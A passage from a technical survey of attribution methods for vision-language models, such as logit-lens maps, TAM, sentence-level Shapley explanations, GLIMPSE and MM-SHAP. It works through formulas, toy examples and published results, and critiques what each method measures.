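The score f sums the log probabilities of only those tokens that become much less likely when the whole image is blurred. When asked who painted a picture, LLaVA-1.5 answered, "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." Blurring the picture hardly changed the probabilities of "painting", "was" and "by", or of the later pieces of the name, "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci", so f leaves out these tokens, which would only have diluted the map.

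On a set of questions about fine visual details, this method scored 0.366 on deletion and 0.811 on insertion with LLaVA-1.5, against 0.679 and 0.441 for Grad-CAM. The gap is less impressive because the search optimises almost exactly what the two scores measure. Iterated integrated attributions, a gradient method that doesn't optimise for them, came close with 0.401 and 0.805. Xing and colleagues also kept only questions whose answers clearly depended on the image, about a third of this set, and they tested only answers to questions, not captions. The maps were still informative, because in a sample that people checked by eye, models sometimes answered correctly while the map highlighted the wrong part of the picture.

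### Reading words from visual tokens

The logit lens is simpler than either approach. A language model ends with a matrix W that turns the last token's vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and so predicts the next word. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist described applying this matrix to other vectors inside a language model. For images, a researcher applies it to each visual token. If z_i is the vector of visual token i at some layer, and k is the vocabulary entry for "cat", then the token's score is

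$$a_i = [\,W z_i\,]_k$$

These scores, arranged in the shape of the picture, form a heat map for "cat". The method needs no gradients, and one run of the model is enough to produce a heat map for every word. Researchers also use it to study how information develops from layer to layer.

However, the model never uses these scores to write the caption. It predicts "cat" from the vector at the end of the text so far, not from the visual tokens' vectors. In most current models, each token can use information only from earlier tokens, and the image comes before the question and the caption. The visual tokens' vectors are therefore fixed before the model writes its first word, so the uncorrected map for "cat" would be the same for any caption of that photograph. This map shows where the visual tokens resemble "cat", but not whether the model used information from those places when it wrote the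 word.

### Subtracting the maps of earlier words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, noticed a more visible defect. The more closely two words in a caption were related, the more alike their maps were. In a caption that mentioned a plate and then a fork, for example, the map for "fork" also lit up much of the plate. They concluded that earlier words leave traces in the maps of later ones, and designed Token Activation Map (TAM) to remove those traces.

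For a word such as "tree", TAM takes these steps:

1. Compute logit-lens maps for "tree" and for every earlier token, including the prompt, and keep only positive values.
2. Score how relevant each earlier token is to "tree" by applying the logit lens to that token's own vector. An earlier "tree" gets zero, so that the word doesn't cancel itself.
3. Average the earlier maps, using these relevances as weights.
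4. Scale the average to match the map for "tree" as closely as possible, by least squares, and subtract it.
5. Remove isolated spikes with a filter that sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 window and averages them, giving the most weight to the middle of the ranking. Then set negative values to zero.

A made-up example with three patches, showing the cat, the leaves and the sky, makes the subtraction concrete. Let the map for "tree" be (3, 4, 1) and the map for the earlier word "cat" be (4, 2, 0). If "cat" is the only earlier word, its map is also the average. The least-squares scale is

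$$s = \frac{3 \times 4 + 4 \times 2 + 1 \times 0}{4^2 + 2^2 + 0^2} = \frac{20}{20} = 1$$

Subtracting gives (−1, 2, 1), and replacing the negative value with zero gives (0, 2, 1). The map for "tree" no longer highlights the cat, and the leaves now clearly have the highest value.

Suppose we add the word "banana", with the map (1, 3, 0). It is more relevant to "tree" than "cat" is, so we give "banana" a weight of 0.75 and "cat" a weight of 0.25. The average becomes (1.75, 2.75, 0), the scale is about 1.53, and the corrected map is roughly (0.3, 0, 1). The leaves, which were the right evidence for "tree", now score 0 because the map for "banana" is also highest on that patch.

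Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", which is too strong a name. If the visual tokens' vectors are fixed before the caption begins, writing "plate" can't have changed the map for "fork". More likely, related words have similar entries in the matrix W, so their maps highlight the same patches. Subtraction then removes what the words have in common, which makes each map more distinctive but doesn't undo an influence of one word on the next.

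TAM's maps match objects better than the plain logit lens's maps do. Li and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, write one-sentence captions for COCO images. For nouns, they measured how far the highlighted area overlapped with the object's outline. For function words such as "and" or "the", they measured how much of the image stayed dark, because they assumed these words have nothing to highlight. The combined score, a harmonic mean of the two, rose from 30.1 for the plain logit lens to 39.1 for TAM. Subtraction alone reached 33.8 and the filter alone 31.6. The combined score rose on all seven models they tried. They also show example maps for videos and conversations with several turns, but give no scores for these.

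They decided against testing faithfulness, because hiding part of the image changes what the model writes. A fixed response would have avoided this problem.

### Changing which words to subtract

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logit lens and makes two changes. One is evidence recomposition, which addresses a problem with the patch grid. An object that straddles several patches can produce a broken-up map, and how it breaks up depends on the grid. The method runs the model on the image at full size, three-quarters size and half size, so that each patch covers a different area, and averages the three maps for the same word.

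Context residualisation reverses TAM's weights. It judges how related two words are by comparing the model's 50 most likely tokens at the two positions, with more emphasis on the top of the lists. The less the lists overlap, the more weight the earlier word's map gets in the average that the method subtracts. The reasoning is that the map of a closely related word probably also contains evidence for the new word. In the example above, swapping the weights to 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "banana" gives an average of (3.25, 2.25, 0), a scale of 1.2 and a corrected map of (0, 1.3, 1), which keeps the leaves.

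The table gives the results of Liang and colleagues on COCO captions from Qwen2-VL-2B. AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation for current models.

| Method | Overlap with objects (nouns) | Image left dark (function words) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.2 | 92.9 | 15.1 |
| AttnLRP | 9.9 | 52.4 | 16.7 |
| Plain logit lens | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 24.8 | 40.1 | 30.6 |
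| TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| Recomposition and residualisation | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

The combined method also came first on all nine models and three datasets tested. But more than half of its lead over TAM in this table comes from darker maps for function words. With residualisation but no recomposition, the overlap with objects was 27.1, slightly below TAM's. Residualisation removed 83% of the evidence outside the outlines of objects, but also 58% of the evidence inside them.

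Liang and colleagues did test faithfulness, with the response held fixed. Removing the 10% of the image that their map ranked highest cut the probability of an object word to a geometric mean of about 30% of its original value, compared with 39% for TAM and 42% for the plain logit lens. So the better-looking maps also highlighted parts of the image that mattered more, at least for nouns that match a labelled object. The advantage nearly disappeared in the insertion test once 30% of the image had been restored. The extra runs made the method about 20% slower than TAM, at just under two seconds per image. LLaVA-CAM, IGOS++ and TAM have since become standard comparisons for newer methods, including the one by Chen, Guo and colleagues that produced the cat example.

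### What a map per word leaves out

Some function words can depend on the image, so a dark map is not always the right answer for them. Li and colleagues' list of function words includes articles and pronouns. In "A man is holding his phone", the choice between "his" and "her" may well come from the picture, and a method that correctly highlighted the man's face would lose points for it. The choice to open a caption with "A" rather than "Two" can also depend on the picture. Xing and colleagues found that the first token of an answer often becomes much less likely when the image is blurred, but they left it out of their score because it mainly sets the form of the sentence.

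When the model splits a word into several tokens, their maps have to be combined by some rule. Li and colleagues score each token's map against the object's outline and keep the best result, so the correct answer is used to choose the explanation. This has little effect on their figures. When Liang and colleagues used the first token's score instead, or the average over the word's tokens, TAM's combined score fell by about half a point, and Liang and colleagues' own method stayed more than five points ahead of it. But common objects rarely have long names. In a long name such as "Leonardo da Vinci", most of the tokens are predictable from the ones before them, so there is little for their maps to explain.

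Relations are harder, and these benchmarks don't score the maps for words like "perched" and "on", which are neither nouns nor on the list of function words. Li and colleagues leave prepositions and numbers off that list because they carry visual information, and Liang and colleagues leave relations and actions to future work. It isn't clear what a correct map for "on" would look like. A map that highlights the cat and the branch would suit "under" as well as "on". The difference is in how the two are arranged, which separate scores for each patch can't represent.

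The same limit applies to whole sentences. Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*, accept that word maps help to check where nouns and verbs come from, but argue that a set of word maps doesn't explain a sentence's meaning, which also depends on how the words combine. They also object to the amount of computation, because Shapley values must be computed separately for every token. The logit lens solves the computation problem, but not the problem of meaning. For example, VALSE pairs "A man shouts at a woman" with "A woman shouts at a man". The sentences contain the same words, so for a given photograph the plain logit lens produces the same set of maps for both, although only one of them is true.

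## Explaining a whole sentence at once

An attribution method changes the input and measures how much a number changes in response. For a single word, that number is the word's probability. A sentence has no ready-made number, so anyone who wants one map for the whole sentence "A cat is perched on a banana tree" must first choose a rule that turns text into a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) call such a rule a scalarizer in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*.

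### Turning a sentence into a number

If the model's probabilities are available, the simplest scalarizer keeps the response fixed and averages the log probabilities of its tokens. For an original text y of n tokens and a changed input x, this gives

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Averaging keeps scores for long and short texts on a similar scale. The averaged score is the logarithm of the geometric mean that Yuan and colleagues use for whole responses. Computing it can require the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, because "cat" may become improbable once the cat is hidden. A service that returns only the few most probable tokens at each step is therefore not enough.

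Many commercial models return only text. In that case the researcher has the model write again from the changed input and measures how similar the new text is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested five such scalarizers alongside the log probability, which they call Log Prob:

| Scalarizer | How it compares the new text with the original |
|---|---|
| Sim | Turns each text into one vector, called an embedding, and takes the cosine similarity |
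| BERT | Gives every token a vector that depends on its context, pairs up the tokens of the two texts and scores the match |
| BART | Takes the probability that a second language model gives the original text when its input is the new text |
| SUMM | Does nearly the same as BART, following an example in the SHAP software library |
| Log NLI | Uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another |

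All five rely on a second model, so the explanation also depends on which differences the second model registers.

### From sentences to phrases

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built their method, MExGen, for long text inputs such as news articles. It works from coarse units to fine ones:

1. Split the article into sentences and score each by how much the scalarizer changes when the sentence is removed or replaced.
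2. Pick the sentences with the strongest scores, three at most.
3. Split those into phrases of up to ten words, leave the other sentences whole, and compute the scores again.

Suppose an article has 30 sentences of six phrases each. Scoring every phrase means scoring 180 units. MExGen first scores the 30 sentences, then splits the three highest-scoring ones into 18 phrases and scores those along with the other 27 sentences, for a total of 75 units. The main risk is that two sentences stating the same fact may both score low, because either one is enough on its own, and then neither is split.

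Two of its scoring methods reduce this risk by changing several units together. C-LIME changes up to three at a time and fits a linear model to the results, using about ten trials per unit. L-SHAP approximates the Shapley value with less computation by considering only combinations of neighbouring units. The third method, leave-one-out, removes one unit at a time.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the methods by removing the highest-ranked 20% of the input step by step and measuring how far the output score fell. The table gives the area under the curve of this drop, so higher is better. The comparison method, PartitionSHAP, explains each output token separately, and the researchers added these explanations together.

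| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news summaries, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD question answering, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

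C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP every time, but by a wide margin only on DistilBART. Even leave-one-out beat PartitionSHAP in three of the five rows.

The scalarizers gave related but distinct explanations. The rank correlation between BERT and SUMM explanations was 0.75 on XSUM and 0.83 on SQuAD, and Log Prob explanations clearly differed from the rest. On XSUM, explanations usually did best when tested with the scalarizer that produced them. Log Prob explanations did well with every scalarizer, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend Log Prob when probabilities are available.

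In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, more participants thought that BERT gave the better account of how the model had produced a summary than chose Log Prob. The split was 54.5% to 35.2% with C-LIME and 60.2% to 34.1% with L-SHAP. Participants saw only an article, a summary and coloured highlights, so they could judge only how plausible the highlights looked, as the paper acknowledges in its list of limitations. The survey therefore doesn't support the conclusion Monteiro Paes and colleagues draw from it, that in some cases nothing is lost by having access only to the text.

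### Hiding regions and comparing captions

Cafagna and colleagues had already applied the Sim approach to images in 2023. They explained whole sentences partly because some captions don't name what they are based on. They tested the approach on the HL dataset, in which people described the scene, the action and the reason for the action in 15,000 photographs. One photograph has the captions "at a sport field", "they are playing a sport" and "they are having fun", and no single word in the last caption points to an object.

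The method first uses the model to caption the full image and embeds that caption. It then hides some regions of the image, generates a new caption with the same model, and computes the cosine similarity between the two captions' embeddings. It repeats this for many combinations of regions and uses Kernel SHAP to estimate each region's Shapley value.

Kernel SHAP fits a linear model in which the similarity equals a constant plus one coefficient for each visible region. For M regions, it weights a combination S of visible regions by

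$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

When the fit includes every combination, these weights make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. With 11 regions, a combination with one visible region has a weight of 0.091, and one with five visible regions has a weight of 0.0007. When there are too many combinations to run, Cafagna and colleagues therefore start with the highest-weighted ones instead of drawing at random, which reduced the error by orders of magnitude in their tests.

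The regions come from the model's own image encoder. A grid of squares would cut a wine glass into pieces, so Cafagna and colleagues use deep feature factorisation, which groups positions where the encoder responds in similar ways. The last layer of the encoder gives a table A with a row for each position in the image and a column for each feature channel. The factorisation approximates it as

$$A \approx HW, \qquad H \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

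where H has only k columns. Each column, arranged in the shape of the image, is a heat map of one group of positions. A threshold turns each heat map into a region, and one extra region covers whatever is left over.

They found that 8 to 12 regions work well. Eleven regions have 2,048 combinations, few enough to run them all, while a grid of 256 squares has about 10⁷⁷. When they ran 2,048 combinations on grids of 16, 64 and 256 squares, the area marked as important shifted from one grid to the next.

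To display the result, the method multiplies each region's Shapley value by its heat map, which produces finer shading within the region. The shading shows how strongly the encoder responded at each point. It doesn't show how much each point affected the caption, because the method hides only whole regions.

Here is a made-up example with two regions, the glass and the face, in a photograph that the model captions "A man drinking a glass of wine":

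| Visible regions | New caption | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | "A black screen" | 0.1 |
| Glass | "A glass of wine" | 0.7 |
| Face | "A man with a beard" | 0.3 |
| Both | "A man drinking a glass of wine" | 1.0 |

With two regions there are only two orders in which to add them, so each Shapley value is the average of two gains:

$$\phi_{\text{glass}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.7-0.1)+(1.0-0.3)\bigr] = 0.65$$

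$$\phi_{\text{face}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.3-0.1)+(1.0-0.7)\bigr] = 0.25$$

The values add up to 0.9, the difference between seeing both regions and seeing neither.

### Another score, another ranking

If we now keep the caption fixed and use the average log probability of its tokens, the values might be −2.0 with neither region visible, −1.6 with the glass, −0.9 with the face and −0.4 with both. The same calculation then gives 0.45 for the glass and 1.15 for the face, which reverses the ranking. This could easily happen with a real model, because "drinking a" in the fixed caption makes "glass" fairly likely even when the glass is hidden, while little except the face makes "man" likely.

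Both rankings are correct, but the similarity score shows which regions lead the model to write something with this meaning, while the log probability shows which regions support this exact wording.

Such reversals also occur in published results. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* had language models write short biographies from lists of facts, then tested several methods of finding the facts behind a given sentence. In the test, the model wrote once from the selected facts alone and once from all the other facts. The result is the difference in how well the sentence's content survived, so higher is better. The paper measured survival in three ways, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B:

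| How the facts were selected | Entailment | Sentence similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Matching the wording | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, using only text output | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |

Matching facts to the sentence by wording alone did worse than the energy-based method on entailment, which tests whether the new text logically supports the sentence. But it beat every other method by a wide margin on log-likelihood, which holds the original sentence fixed and so favours facts that contain the same words.

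The energy-based method is meant to attribute sentences with fewer queries to the language model. It trains a scoring network to give low "energy" to genuine pairs of prompt and response and higher energy to mismatched ones. A second network then learns to choose the prompt sentences that best fit a given response sentence. Training takes 20,000 queries to the language model, but after that an explanation needs none. LIME used 1,000 queries for each prompt, so the energy-based method uses fewer in total when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. But its explanations come from an imitation of the model, and LIME, which queries the model directly, did better on all three scores. The paper covers only text, and a version for captions would need a scoring network that also takes image regions.

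### How well the image regions worked

Cafagna and colleagues tested their method on OFA, a model that can caption images and answer questions about them. For the answer "drinking", the encoder's regions kept the glass as a single unit, while a grid of 12 squares split it across several. In other examples, the highlighted area was broader for questions about where a photograph was taken than for questions about what someone was doing. These examples are encouraging but too few to show how often the method works.

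Regions can overlap, although Shapley calculations assume they don't. Across 1,000 images, the overlap averaged only 0.77% of the pixels. Cafagna and colleagues tried assigning each overlapping patch to just one region. This usually made little difference, but it substantially changed the explanation in one example, which they chose for its clarity. They conclude that forcing regions not to overlap damages them. The example also suggests that the method can be sensitive to small changes in the borders of its regions.

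Some regions are also hard to interpret. Of the ten found in one photograph, three matched a face, a glass and a shirt, and the others included edges and corners of the picture. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk introduced deep feature factorisation in 2018 for convolutional encoders, such as OFA's. Cafagna and colleagues found that the method gives coarser regions with encoders that divide the image into patches, as most current models do. A separate segmentation model can supply sharper regions for any captioner, but those regions don't reflect how the captioner divides the picture.

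For the human evaluation, 14 AI researchers, most of them doctoral students, rated explanations of answers about 40 images. They gave scores from 1 (full agreement) to 5 (full disagreement) to three statements, so lower is better:

| Statement | Grid squares | Encoder regions |
|---|---|---|
| The highlighted areas are detailed enough | 2.46 | 2.18 |
| They cover everything relevant | 2.48 | 2.50 |
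| I feel I understand how the system decides | 2.51 | 2.32 |

The encoder regions did slightly better on detail and satisfaction and about the same on coverage. The differences were small compared with the spread of the ratings (standard deviations of about 1.4), and the median was 2 in every case. The raters also agreed poorly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some raters said wrong captions had affected their scores for the explanations, although the ratings barely correlated with caption quality.

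The evaluation also didn't test the central idea, that one map for a whole sentence is better than a map for each word. Both conditions used the same sentence similarity and differed only in how they divided the image. Several of the published examples have answers of only a word or two, such as "drinking" and "eating", so the distinction hardly matters for them. Cafagna and colleagues ran no deletion or insertion tests either, so the case for sentence-level maps is based mainly on their argument about meaning.

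### What a similarity score can miss

An embedding summarises a whole text in one vector, and small words can change the meaning without moving the vector much. "Two dogs on a beach" and "Three dogs on a beach" share a topic and most of their words. If hiding one dog changes the caption from "three" to "two", the similarity may fall only from 1.0 to 0.97, so that dog gets almost no credit for the number. Adding or removing a negation, as in "There are no animals shown", can also change the similarity very little. Log NLI is better suited to such cases because it tests whether one text follows from the other, though it depends on how well the entailment model handles numbers and negation.

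Longer texts make the problem worse. The energy-based paper describes a risk of "embedding dilution" when a paragraph is encoded as one vector, so it compares the target sentence with each new sentence separately and keeps the highest similarity.

A similarity score also changes only when the text does. If hiding the face lowers the caption's probability from 0.5 to 0.3 but the model still writes the same words, the similarity stays at exactly 1. *Visually Grounded Language Generation*, Cafagna's doctoral thesis, which includes the sentence-level method, describes experiments on another captioning model. Cafagna removed objects typical of a scene and found that the model's confidence often shifted in the captions that stayed word for word the same. Log probability can detect such shifts.

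When the response is fixed, the model already has all the words, so it can compute the probability of every token in a single pass. Running 2,048 masked images through the model once each gives Shapley values for all nine tokens of the cat caption, as well as for their average log probability. Cafagna and colleagues' objection that word-level Shapley values take too much computation therefore largely doesn't apply to fixed responses.

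Regenerating the caption is slower because the model has to write one token at a time. For 2,048 captions of nine tokens, it takes more than 18,000 steps, although the later steps in each caption take less computation than a full pass. Word-level SHAP needs more computation if the researcher also hides earlier words of the caption, since that adds many more combinations. The stronger practical reason to regenerate is that it works with models that return only text.

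### Random output and rival sentences

When a system draws tokens at random, similarity scores become noisy. Suppose pairs of captions for the same unaltered photograph have an average similarity of 0.85. If hiding a region lowers the similarity to 0.80, the drop may be due to chance. Averaging over ten captions for each masked image cuts the random variation to about a third, but takes ten times as much computation. The energy-based paper averaged its tests over three random seeds. A researcher can avoid the noise by always taking the most probable token, but then the explanation describes a system that behaves differently from the one people use.

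The probabilities of a fixed response contain no sampling noise. But if the model was equally likely to write "A cat is perched on a banana tree" and "A cat sits in a banana tree", it wrote the first one because of random sampling, and no part of the image explains the choice.

Often the more useful question is why the model wrote this sentence and not a particular alternative. For the written sentence y and an alternative y′, a natural score is the difference

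$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y' \mid x)$$

Because Shapley values are linear, the explanation of this difference is the difference between the two explanations. Take the photograph behind "There are four zebras", and suppose the Shapley values are as follows:

| Region | "There are four zebras" | "There are six zebras" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest zebra | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| The three behind it | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

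The nearest zebra matters most for the written sentence, but mainly because it makes "zebras" likely, which helps both sentences equally. The three zebras behind it explain why the model wrote "four" instead of "six".

This again compares a caption with a foil, but the two sentences never appear together in the prompt. The model scores each as its own output, so the explanation covers the computation it uses to write. The contrast also helps with pairs such as "A man shouts at a woman" and "A woman shouts at a man", because it cancels what the sentences have in common. The map still can't depict who is shouting at whom, but it can show which regions raise one version's score relative to the other's.

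The answer depends on the alternative. Comparing "four zebras" with "four horses", for example, would probably highlight the stripes. A longer alternative also tends to have a lower total log probability because it has more tokens. The comparison is therefore cleanest when the sentences differ in a single phrase.

### Combining word maps into one

A sentence-level map can also be a combination of word-level maps. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, makes a map for each token and adds them up with different weights:

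$$R = \sum_t \beta_t R_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t\,a_t}{\sum_k p_k\,a_k}$$

R_t is the map for token t, p_t is the probability the model gave that token, and a_t measures how strongly the token depended on the words of the prompt. To make each map, GLIMPSE multiplies the attention weights by their gradients and keeps the positive results, which mark places where more attention would have made the token more likely. It then accumulates these results through the layers, giving later layers more weight. This takes one backward pass per generated token. Chen and colleagues also explain whole sentences, but they search for the image regions that best support a chosen stretch of text.

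Shen tested GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL, a 32-billion-parameter model, using questions for which people had marked the relevant parts of the image. The deletion and insertion scores below cover the highest-ranked 30% of the image, and the last column shows how well each map's ranking agrees with the human maps.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation with human maps |
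|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.723 | 0.249 | 0.015 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.782 | 0.251 | 0.020 |
| Earlier attention-gradient method, last 12 layers | 0.719 | 0.321 | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.424 | 0.250 |
| Human maps | 0.589 | 0.502 | – |

GLIMPSE clearly beat the other automatic methods here, but Shen took a plain average over tokens for those methods and didn't test any method that finds important regions by hiding parts of the image. The human maps did better still, even though the people who made them knew nothing about the model. Apparently Qwen2.5-VL relied on much the same regions as people do, and GLIMPSE found only some of them.

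The weights also affect what a reader can learn from the map. In one example, the model listed noodles among the foods in a photograph that contained no noodles. Its confidence in the word was low, so "noodles" had little weight in the combined map. Shen presents this as an advantage, but someone checking the answer for mistakes would want that word to stand out and would have to look at its separate map.

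High confidence isn't evidence that a word came from the image either. If the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.6 and the predictable fragment "ched" 0.99, and both depended equally on the prompt, "ched" would count 1.65 times as much in the combined map. In Shen's comparison of settings, weighting by confidence improved agreement with human maps. Without it, a measure of how strongly the map highlights the places people marked fell from 1.014 to 0.798. But the comparison didn't include deletion or insertion scores, so it doesn't show whether the weighting makes the map more faithful to the model.

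## Whether a word comes from the image or from habits of language

An attribution map shows which parts of a picture most support a word, but not how much the word depended on the picture. Researchers usually rescale each map for display, so the map for "tree" can look as definite as the map for "cat", even though the preceding word "banana" makes "tree" likely without any picture.

A model's language prior is what it would tend to write from the preceding text alone. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how such models neglect images, cites the question "What color is the banana?", which a model can answer with "yellow" whatever the picture shows. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so the answer is usually right and the model's reliance on its language prior goes unnoticed.

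### With the picture and without it

The obvious way to measure the prior is to keep the response fixed and score a word twice, once with the image and once without. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hallucination, does this for whole claims. Let c be a claim of m tokens, h the text before it, I the image and I₀ an input of the same shape filled with zeros. The evidence that the image provides for the claim is

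$$E(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[\log p(c_i \mid I, h, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}) - \log p(c_i \mid I_0, h, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})\bigr]$$

Suppose the image raises the probability of "cat" from 0.02 to 0.80 and that of "tree" from 0.70 to 0.72. Then "cat" scores about 3.7 and "tree" about 0.03. These scores determine how much of a response the method keeps. In the paper, they count only as evidence relative to the zero-filled input, not as a measure of whether a claim is correct.

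There are many ways to take an image away, and they give different results. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept on average 70–80% of their original accuracy. But GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when it was told that there was no image and asked to guess. The same model therefore has at least two "no image" baselines, depending on the prompt. In a separate test with the images silently removed, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. A score "without the image" may thus reflect visual details that the model made up.

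Comparing a word's probability only with no image and with the full image can also hide the image's influence. Chen and colleagues point out that the probability can rise and then fall as parts of the image reappear. Suppose "tree" has a probability of 0.70 with no image and 0.95 when only the leaves are visible. The thick green stem then makes "plant" a strong alternative, and "tree" drops to 0.72 for the full image. The first and last values differ by only 0.02, although parts of the image moved the probability by more than 0.2 in each direction.

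### Dividing the credit between text and image

Parcalabescu and Frank avoid relying on two extremes by using Shapley values, which average over many partly hidden inputs. Their measure, MM-SHAP, was originally for models that score image-text pairs. They extended it to models that write:

1. For each output token t, compute a Shapley value for every input token j, counting both the words of the prompt and the image patches.
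2. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values for that output token, so that all output tokens are on the same scale.
3. Average the results over the T output tokens, keeping the plus and minus signs.
4. Add up the absolute values of these averages, separately for text and image.

In symbols, with φ for the Shapley values:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \bar r_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t, \qquad \text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\bar r_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\bar r_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\bar r_j|}$$

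The calculation never uses the correct answer, so it works equally well when the model is wrong.

The table shows results for four models on 100 examples per dataset. For VQA, the models answered questions about photographs in their own words. In the COCO test, they chose between a caption that fitted the picture and one that didn't.

| Model | Released | VQA: text share | VQA: accuracy | COCO: text share | COCO: accuracy |
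|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | October 2023 | 87% | 72% | 88% | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | January 2024 | 97% | 39% | 96% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | January 2024 | 89% | 61% | 92% | 100% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | August 2024 | 85% | 86% | 87% | 100% |

On VQA, the models with higher text shares were less accurate, as we would expect if using the image too little leads to mistakes. But this pattern comes from only four models, all small and now old. The shares also apply only to answers, and the image's share was larger when the same models explained their answers.

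### What a text share of 90% means

A model can have a high text share and still use the picture, so these figures don't mean that about 90% of an answer comes from habit. On COCO, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral had a text share of 96% and chose the right caption every time. It could hardly have done so without the picture, unless the wording alone showed which captions were wrong.

This happens because "text" includes the question. If we hide the words that ask for a choice between A and B, the probability of "A" drops sharply, so MM-SHAP correctly credits those words. But the text share doesn't distinguish following an instruction from guessing out of habit.

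The share also barely changes with the task. BakLLaVA's stayed between 87% and 89% on every VALSE test, while its accuracy at picking captions over foils ranged from 67% to 98%. Parcalabescu and Frank also compared GQA, another set of questions about images, with a version rebalanced to make habitual answers less useful. No model's share differed by more than four percentage points between the two. If the share measured reliance on habit, it would probably have changed more.

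Some of the arithmetic is questionable too. Because the signs survive until after the averaging, a patch that helps one word and hurts another can vanish:

| Output word | Prompt | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| "tree" | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0 |

The text share here is 100%, even though the patch accounted for 40% of the contributions to each word. Taking absolute values before averaging would give a text share of 60%. Text contributions can cancel in the same way. VQA answers are usually short, so contributions have few chances to cancel, and cancellation probably doesn't explain the high shares in the table. It would matter much more for captions. Parcalabescu and Frank say they can't certify that averaging is better than the alternatives.

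The result can also depend on how the researcher divides the image. Suppose the text contributes 0.6 and two neighbouring patches contribute +0.25 and −0.15. The text share is 60%. If a coarser grid merges the patches and their contributions add up, the merged patch contributes 0.10 and the text share rises to 86%. Parcalabescu and Frank match the number of patches to the length of the text to treat the two sides fairly. Most images therefore get 16 patches for models that score and 36 for models that write, because the latter have longer prompts. They conclude that models that write rely more on text than models that score do, but the two kinds of model were also given different prompts and grids.

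Estimation error adds to the problem. For p input tokens they sample 2p + 1 combinations, so with 36 patches and 36 text tokens they sample 145 of about 5 × 10²¹ possible combinations. A token with no real effect will rarely get an estimate of exactly zero, and taking absolute values turns the error into an apparent contribution.

*When Language Overrules* (2025), which used attention instead of Shapley values, also found that text dominates. It sorted exam-style questions by how strongly LLaVA-1.5's attention favoured text, and compared the model's accuracy with and without the image. Attention favoured text most on the questions where the image mattered most for the answer. The paper takes this as a sign that the model allocates its attention badly. But Zhang and colleagues had already shown, by removing image tokens, that tokens with little attention can have a large influence, so the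 result may reflect the limits of attention as a measure more than a fault in the model.

A single share for a long answer also hides how the model's reliance on the image changes as the answer proceeds. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaks in the first steps of a long answer and then drops quickly. Removing the visual tokens at different points confirmed that the model's dependence on them changes. On video benchmarks, the model could drop up to 65% of its prompt tokens during generation with no loss of performance.

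### Adding the picture back piece by piece

EAGLE, the method by Chen and colleagues, scores each word by how much it relies on the image. It first ranks regions of the image by how much they support the chosen words, then tracks each word's probability as it reveals the regions in that order.

The regions are superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. An algorithm called SLICO draws them so that their borders tend to follow edges in the picture. The main experiments use 64 per image. Let V be the set of all regions, S a selection of them, and T the positions of the words to explain. EAGLE scores the selection by

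$$F(S) = \underbrace{\sum_{t \in T} p(y_t \mid S, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}_{\text{sufficiency}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t \in T} \bigl[1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\bigr]}_{\text{necessity}}$$

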